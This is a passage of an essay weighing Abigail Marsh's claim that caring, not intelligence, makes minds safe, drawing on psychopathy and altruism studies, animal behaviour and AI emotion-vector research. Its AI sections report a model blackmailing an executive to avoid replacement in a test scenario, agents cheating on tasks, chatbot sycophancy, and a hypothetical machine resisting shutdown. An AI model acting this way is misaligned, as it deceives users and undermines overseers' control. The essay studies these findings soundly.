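This goes beyond correlation, because changing the neurons changed the behaviour. But the two sets of neurons overlap only partly, and other kinds of help may have other sources. Mice sometimes pull at the tongue of an anaesthetised cagemate, which helps it wake. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (2025) traces that behaviour to a circuit that starts in the thalamus. Grooming also doesn't show that a mouse cares in Marsh's sense, for the other's sake. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that a rodent that helps may only be trying to end its own alarm.

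Every mammal species has some form of parental care, but few are known for risking their lives for strangers. Human altruism may have developed from the parenting system, but something else must explain why care came to extend to so many more individuals in humans than in most other species.

### Young people with callous traits

Marsh began with people who seem to care little about others. In *Reduced Amygdala Response to Fearful Expressions in Children and Adolescents*, Marsh, Finger and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 36 people aged 10 to 17 as they looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces. Twelve had serious behaviour problems and callous-unemotional traits (little guilt and little empathy), which in adults form part of psychopathy. Another twelve had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the remaining twelve were healthy.

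The amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the callous group than in either of the others, but the groups did not differ in their response to angry or neutral faces. In the callous group, amygdala activity was also less closely coupled with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, especially in those with the most severe symptoms. The comparison with the ADHD group matters because many callous children also have ADHD, which might otherwise have explained the result. NIMH, the American institute where the researchers did the work, described the study in its summary, *Cold, Unfeeling Traits Linked to Distinctive Brain Patterns in Kids*, as apparently the first to find this pattern in young people. A year later, Jones, Laurens and colleagues (2009) reported a similar result in *Amygdala Hypoactivity to Fearful Faces in Boys With Conduct Problems*, which compared 17 boys with callous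 traits with 13 others.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

For the other extreme, Marsh chose people who had given a kidney to a stranger. These donors undergo surgery and may never learn who received the kidney. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (2026), a paper on children who choose to become vegetarian, cites an estimate of about 4,000 such donations in the United States between 2001 and 2022.

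In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists*, Marsh, Stoycos and colleagues (2014) compared 19 organ donors with 20 people who had never donated. The donors' right amygdala was about 8% larger and responded more strongly to fearful faces. Both differences are the opposite of those reported in psychopathy, which is the basis for Marsh's idea of a "caring continuum" with most people somewhere in the middle. But WGBH's *The Biology of Altruism* (2014) reported that most of the tests found no difference between donors and others. When researchers run many tests on so few people, one or two differences can appear by chance.

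Her group later studied how donors respond to a stranger's pain. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019), donors and controls expected and then felt pain in the scanner, and watched a stranger go through the same thing. The researchers trained software to recognise each person's own pattern of brain activity during distress and measured how closely the pattern during watching resembled it. In parts of the brain that respond to pain, the resemblance was stronger in donors. But for pain itself, as opposed to the expectation of it, the difference disappeared when the researchers asked everyone to empathise. Ordinary people could apparently respond as the donors did, but were less inclined to do so unprompted.

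Generosity gives a more direct measure of caring than brain activity does. Psychologists ask people to imagine a list of 100 acquaintances, from the closest (number 1) to someone they barely know (number 100), and to say how much money they would give up so that a particular person on the list received a fixed sum. The answers usually follow a curve,

*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*),

where *N* is the other person's place on the list, *v* is the amount given up, *V* is the amount the chooser would give up at no distance at all, and *k* measures how fast generosity falls. Suppose *V* is $80. Someone with a *k* of 0.05 would give up about $76 for the closest person and $13 for the most distant. With a *k* of 0.01 the figures would be about $79 and $40.

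Kidney donors' generosity falls unusually slowly as recipients become more socially distant. In a study published in 2023, Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues scanned donors and ordinary volunteers while they chose whether to share, to find out whether the donors were suppressing selfish impulses. They saw no sign of that effort. The groups differed in regions that track how much an outcome is worth, including the amygdala. Georgetown University's *The Neuroscience Behind Superhuman Acts of Generosity* concluded that the donors "sincerely care". A brain scan can't establish sincerity, but the result counts against the idea that donors are ordinary people with more willpower. A course of meditation on kindness did not make the ordinary volunteers more generous.

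The group's largest comparison, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023), by Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues, covered 554 people. Of these, 347 had helped others at great cost, including organ donors, aid workers and 27 people with medals for risking their lives in rescues. Three features best distinguished them from the controls. They scored higher on honesty and humility, their generosity fell more slowly toward people less close to them, and emergencies upset them less. Their lower distress fits the distinction between caring about others and sharing their feelings.

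Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 donors with 58 matched controls. The donors cared more about preventing harm, but no more about other moral concerns. They agreed more strongly that everybody's welfare counts equally, but were no more likely to approve of hurting one person to benefit many.

### Why psychopathy matters to the argument

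People with strong psychopathic traits are Marsh's best evidence that a mind can work well in most ways and still be dangerous. They want things, often intensely. In 2010, Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues found that healthy volunteers with more impulsive and antisocial traits had a stronger response in the nucleus accumbens when they expected money. Many people with psychopathic traits can also read others well enough to charm or deceive them. But in a 2008 review of earlier studies, Marsh and James Blair found that antisocial people were particularly poor at recognising fear, the signal that is supposed to prompt care.

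Callous people also complicate Marsh's account of wanting, which gives the amygdala a central part. Her imaging work links callousness to a weakly responding amygdala, yet callous people are not passive. She could answer that their amygdala responds weakly to other people's fear but normally to rewards. The systems for wanting and caring would then be partly separate, which would help her second claim, because a machine could want things without caring about others.

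### Doubts about the amygdala findings

Since 2015, other researchers have questioned how consistent the brain findings in psychopathy are. Jalava and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, counted the individual results from studies of brain structure in people assessed for psychopathy. Even excluding exploratory studies, about 67% of the results showed no relationship with psychopathy. Reviews of the field had cited far fewer of these null results, so the evidence would have looked more consistent to their readers than it was.

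Results on brain activity are also mixed. In *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, Deming and Koenigs (2020) pooled earlier scanning studies and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity in the amygdala overall, not less. Two years later, Philip Deming and colleagues reviewed 81 studies of adults and 53 of young people. Most had found no relationship between psychopathy and the amygdala, and reports of weak responses were more common among the studies with the least statistical power. The review gives reason to distrust small studies like Marsh's from 2008, which had twelve callous participants.

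Defenders of the amygdala theory can reply that the amygdala has several parts, and Deming and Koenigs allow that some may be overactive in psychopathy and others underactive. Results also depend on the task. In *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013), Marsh had already objected that some studies of fear used pictures, such as a car accident, that are unpleasant but not frightening. Larger samples have given the theory limited support. In 2024 Yidian Gao and colleagues combined scans of more than a thousand young people with conduct disorder, a pattern of serious antisocial behaviour, and a similar number without it. The amygdala was slightly smaller in those with the disorder, though many of them were not especially callous.

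Even a reliable difference would not show that the amygdala causes caring. Marsh scanned the donors after they had given a kidney, so the experience might have changed them, or some earlier cause might explain both the donation and the brain difference. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* (2018), a study by another group, avoids part of this problem because it measured the response to fear before the helping. It found that the way seven-month-old babies responded to fearful faces predicted how much they helped an adult at fourteen months, but this is still a correlation.

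Marsh's second claim could hold even without the evidence about the amygdala, because it requires only that caring vary separately from intelligence and desire. The behaviour of callous people and of kidney donors shows this without brain scans.

### Dolphins and sharks

Marsh's contrast between dolphins and sharks is partly right, because dolphins do help one another. A bottlenose calf nurses for about 18 months, according to *The Dolphin in History*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) described mothers that refused to leave their dead calves while companions helped hold the bodies up. Adults also help other adults. After a dynamite blast stunned a dolphin off Florida in 1954, observers saw two others swim beneath it and lift it to the surface to breathe. Off South Korea in 2008, several dolphins made a raft of their bodies under a companion that could barely swim.

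The evidence that dolphins protect people consists mostly of anecdotes. In 2004 dolphins circled the lifeguard Rob Howes and three girls off New Zealand for about 40 minutes, and Howes saw a great white shark nearby. He believed the dolphins were shielding the swimmers, but they may have been bunching together for their own safety. Nobody has counted how often such incidents happen, so Marsh's word "frequently" is a guess. The anecdotes also favor rescues, because anyone whom dolphins pushed out to sea would not have survived to report it.

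Dolphins can also be violent. In 1998 Tony Patterson and colleagues reported that most harbour porpoises found dead on the coast of north-east Scotland showed signs of attack by bottlenose dolphins. Dolphins had also killed five of the eight bottlenose calves examined from the same area. The porpoises were about the size of calves, which suggests the two kinds of attack are related. In 1994 a dolphin in Brazil killed a man who had reportedly been harassing it, and since 2022 dolphins have injured dozens of bathers on the coast of Fukui in Japan.

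Marsh is right about the main point on sharks, since no shark species is known to look after its young once they are born or hatched. Some mothers do invest a lot before then. Spiny dogfish carry their young for nearly two years, and lemon sharks in the Bahamas return to their own birthplace to give birth. But not all sharks are "solitary". Grey reef sharks in the Pacific keep the same companions for years, apparently without helping them, so living in groups is not enough to produce caring. Cichlid fish and poison frogs also tend their young, although Marsh's wording might suggest that only mammals and birds do.

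The comparison therefore illustrates Marsh's idea but isn't evidence for it. Dolphins and sharks differ in ancestry, brain size and social life as well as in parental care, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Dolphins are also a less comforting model than she intended. Like the mice that nurse some pups and kill others, they protect certain individuals and attack others. A machine that cared only in this way would be safe for the people it cared about but possibly for nobody else.

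## Evidence from AI systems since 2015

Marsh predicted that a machine without feelings would stay passive. When she wrote, most AI systems labelled pictures, translated text or played games, so there was little to test the prediction against. Companies now sell AI agents, which choose and take actions to carry out tasks with many steps. These agents do not stay passive, though nobody has shown that they feel anything.

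### How a program chooses between an apple and an orange

Most agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. At each step the model computes a score for every word it could produce next (strictly, for every token, which may be only part of a word). A rule called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that someone asks for a fruit, that only two answers are possible, and that "apple" scores 2 and "orange" scores 1. Softmax raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

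P(apple) = *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 73%

P(orange) = *e*¹ / (*e*² + *e*¹) = 2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 27%

The program picks at random with those odds. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same odds. An operator can make the program pick the higher-scoring option more often by dividing both scores by a number below one, called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the apple's chance to 88%.

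The scores come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word of an existing text and the training procedure corrects it. If the next word is actually "orange", the model's 27% was 73 points too low, so the procedure raises the orange's score and lowers the apple's in proportion to that error. If each score moves by half of 0.73, the apple's score falls to about 1.63, the orange's rises to about 1.37, and the apple's chance falls to 57%. A real model computes its scores from billions of internal numbers, and the procedure adjusts those numbers rather than the scores themselves. In a later stage, post-training, people or automatic checks grade the model's answers, and the procedure makes the words in well-graded answers more likely.

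This process can be described without referring to feelings, and the program never gets stuck, because it breaks ties between scores at random. Marsh could point out, correctly, that the scores reflect the preferences of people who do feel, since people wrote the text and graded the answers. But those people don't have to be present when the program chooses.

### What agents do

An agent makes such choices repeatedly. The model writes a command, another program runs it, and the result is added to the text that the model continues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task agents can complete this way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model is expected to complete on half of its attempts. Agents are usually several times faster than people on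 the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, agents also cheat in under 1% to more than 60% of runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

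Models do worse on tasks without checkable answers. METR asked some of them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This looks a little like Marsh's distinction between solving problems and making decisions, although the models did produce designs and scores, so they showed poor judgement rather than being unable to decide. A more ordinary explanation is that developers can train a model more easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

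Elliot could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. An agent with that problem would not get through a debugging task that takes a skilled person several hours. That AI systems have completed such tasks therefore counts against Marsh's picture of a bedbound machine, though finishing an assigned task is very different from rising up.

### Whether agents have goals of their own

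The simplest explanation is that acting does not require feeling. If so, the scores rank the options, which Marsh thought only a felt pang could do, and her first claim is false. This explanation fits the view of the 2015 contributors who thought goals were enough to make a machine dangerous. It assumes that the agents feel nothing, which is plausible but unproven. Marsh might reply that agents only solve problems and never decide. But if "deciding" means choosing with feeling, her claim is true by definition and no longer reassuring, because an agent that deletes a company's files does the same damage whether or not its choice counts as a decision.

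Another possibility is that the agents borrow their goals from the people who train and instruct them. A language model produces nothing until someone gives it text, and in that respect it resembles the patient who stays in bed. A narrow form of Marsh's claim would still hold, because a person does the wanting. But a user who asks for working software leaves nearly all the choices along the way to the agent. Elliot's employer also told him what to do, and he still could not carry it through, which Marsh attributed to his lack of feeling. On her account, a borrowed goal should not have been enough for a machine either.

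The agents might also contain something that works like wanting or emotion. Researchers have begun to look for it inside language models.

### Emotion representations in language models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character in each story feeling that emotion. Then they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

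The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about having taken the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

To see whether the patterns affect choices, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They compared the model's scores for the answers "A" and "B" and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess. Being "trusted with something important to someone" rated 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" pattern tended to have low ones (−0.74).

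The researchers then steered the model by adding a pattern to its activations while it processed half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" pattern raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity previously tied with another would be chosen over it about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. These are stated preferences, and a model might not act on them.

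Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, reports that steering also changed what the model did in a fictional scenario. An early version of the model played an email assistant at a company. It read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The version Anthropic released rarely behaves this way. In other tests, the "desperate" pattern changed the model's behaviour while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a model's tone is a poor guide to what is driving it.

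Other groups have found similar patterns in other models. Steering had measurable effects in all nine small models in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), and *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that the patterns are consistent across datasets and languages. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that information about emotion can be present in a model without influencing its output, so researchers have to intervene on a pattern to show that it has an effect.

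Steering can show that a pattern affects behaviour, but not that the model feels anything. Representing emotions helps a program predict human writing, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. The same patterns respond to characters in a story and to the assistant that the model plays. Sofroniew and colleagues note that, by this logic, a model probably also represents hunger, although it has no body. They found no lasting emotional state. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters to the current stretch of text, though the model can use earlier parts of a conversation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". The Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether such findings can teach us about biological brains.

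If the patterns involve feeling, Marsh's first claim still stands, since the machines that act would also feel. But she would have been wrong to think such machines were unlikely anytime soon, and her warning about sharks would apply to products already on sale. If the patterns involve no feeling, the first claim fails, because they are an example of wanting without feeling, which some researchers think also occurs in humans. Steering experiments can't show which is true, because the patterns would have the same effects either way.

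### Empathic words and caring

Surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

In a study published in *Communications Psychology*, a team led by Penn State researchers let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI, and asked them to rate the responses for empathy and effort. Two of the researchers, Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger, describe the results in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026). Participants rated the AI's responses as more empathetic and felt more heard and cared for, yet they still preferred to receive empathy from a human. In one of the studies, the AI scored higher than trained crisis responders most of the time. People who used AI often were no more willing to choose it.

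Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its responses. Wenger says it is unclear whether they really perceived effort or were answering as if the AI were a person. Either way, they were judging text, and kind text from a language model is weak evidence of caring. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues that such models give us "a synthesis of human empathy" by combining what countless people have written to console one another. Averaging removes individual lapses, much as the average of many guesses at a cow's weight comes close to the real weight. A model trained this way would produce comforting sentences whether or not it cared.

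People's impressions of an AI also depend on what they expect of it. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, cite an experiment in which researchers led participants to believe that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who expected it to care found it more empathetic than the others did.

Tagesson and Stenseke, who cite a 2018 review by Marsh, distinguish cognitive and affective empathy from the motivation to support another's wellbeing, which is close to what Marsh calls caring. They think AI already has some cognitive empathy but may never have affective empathy, and they accept that people can reasonably dispute whether it has the motivation. Even so, they expect people to accept AI empathy as genuine once a system devotes itself to one person above all others. Such devotion might well convince the user, but it would be the same selective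 care that makes dolphins a doubtful model for machine builders.

Better evidence of caring would come from cases where pleasing people and helping them require different actions. People who donate a kidney to a stranger may never be thanked. Chatbots often fail an easier test, because they tend to be sycophantic and agree with users whose beliefs or plans are harmful. A system that told people unwelcome truths would at least be acting as a caring friend would, although developers could train that behaviour too.

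Anthropic found that when a user writes that everything is terrible, the model's "loving" emotion pattern becomes active both before and during its sympathetic reply, so the reply is not just a stock phrase. But Sofroniew and colleagues saw the same pattern in all twelve situations they tested, including a child's first steps and a quiet afternoon with tea. It may reflect a general tendency to answer warmly, which is different from being moved by someone's trouble.

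### Proposals for machines that care

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has given advice close to Marsh's. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called for developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people and doubts that people could keep them submissive. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He also argued that a machine with such instincts would not want to remove them, because it would not want people to die.

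Like Marsh, Hinton starts from parental care. He puts humans in the place of the young, where Nørretranders, in the 2015 volume, had put the machines. But Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build parental instincts into AI. In mothers, these instincts come from hormones, brain circuits and a long evolutionary history, none of which a language model shares. Evolution also did not make maternal care unconditional, as the mice that attack pups show.

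The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection matters even if the maternal instincts work perfectly, because a good mother constantly overrules her baby, and adults may not want a machine to do that to them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He proposed machines that can only pursue goals people give them, within built-in limits that include empathy and submission to humans. He compared these limits to animal instincts. His version keeps people in charge, but it works only if engineers can specify empathy precisely enough to build it in.

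Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that most work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising emotions and displaying the right response. A machine with only those skills would resemble a sociopath, who understands other people's pain without being troubled by it. They propose making the machine vulnerable by giving it something like a body, with internal conditions it must keep within safe limits. It could then learn to treat signs of harm in others as it treats harm to itself.

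This approach is closer to Marsh's view than Hinton's proposal is, because it bases caring on feeling, or something like it. It also carries the risk she warned about, because a machine with something to lose has a reason to protect itself, possibly from the people who can switch it off. If the vulnerability worked and the empathy did not, the machine would, like a shark, look after itself without caring about others. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects to such projects for a different reason. In 2021 he called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so, because they might suffer.

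Others doubt that engineers can build the vulnerability at all. In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant agree that caring depends on having a stake in one's own survival, but argue that only living things have one. They cite Bekkers and Ciaunica's point that a computer can simulate a rainstorm perfectly without getting wet. In their view, a program that keeps a simulated body within limits likewise has nothing at risk. This may well be right about genuine care, but for safety it matters more whether the simulated stake changes what the machine does to people, which researchers can test.

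Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, one of Damasio's co-authors on the 2023 paper, ran such a test in 2024. They trained simulated agents to keep an internal state, such as an energy level, near a healthy value. Some agents could observe a partner's state, a simple form of cognitive empathy. Others had their own state tied to the partner's, so that the partner's decline harmed them too. In three simple environments, agents learned to help when the states were tied together, but not when they could only observe the partner's state.

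That result supports Marsh's ranking of caring above understanding. It does not show that the helpful agents cared in her sense, since each was still maintaining its own state. A more capable machine might learn to cut the link to its partner instead of helping.
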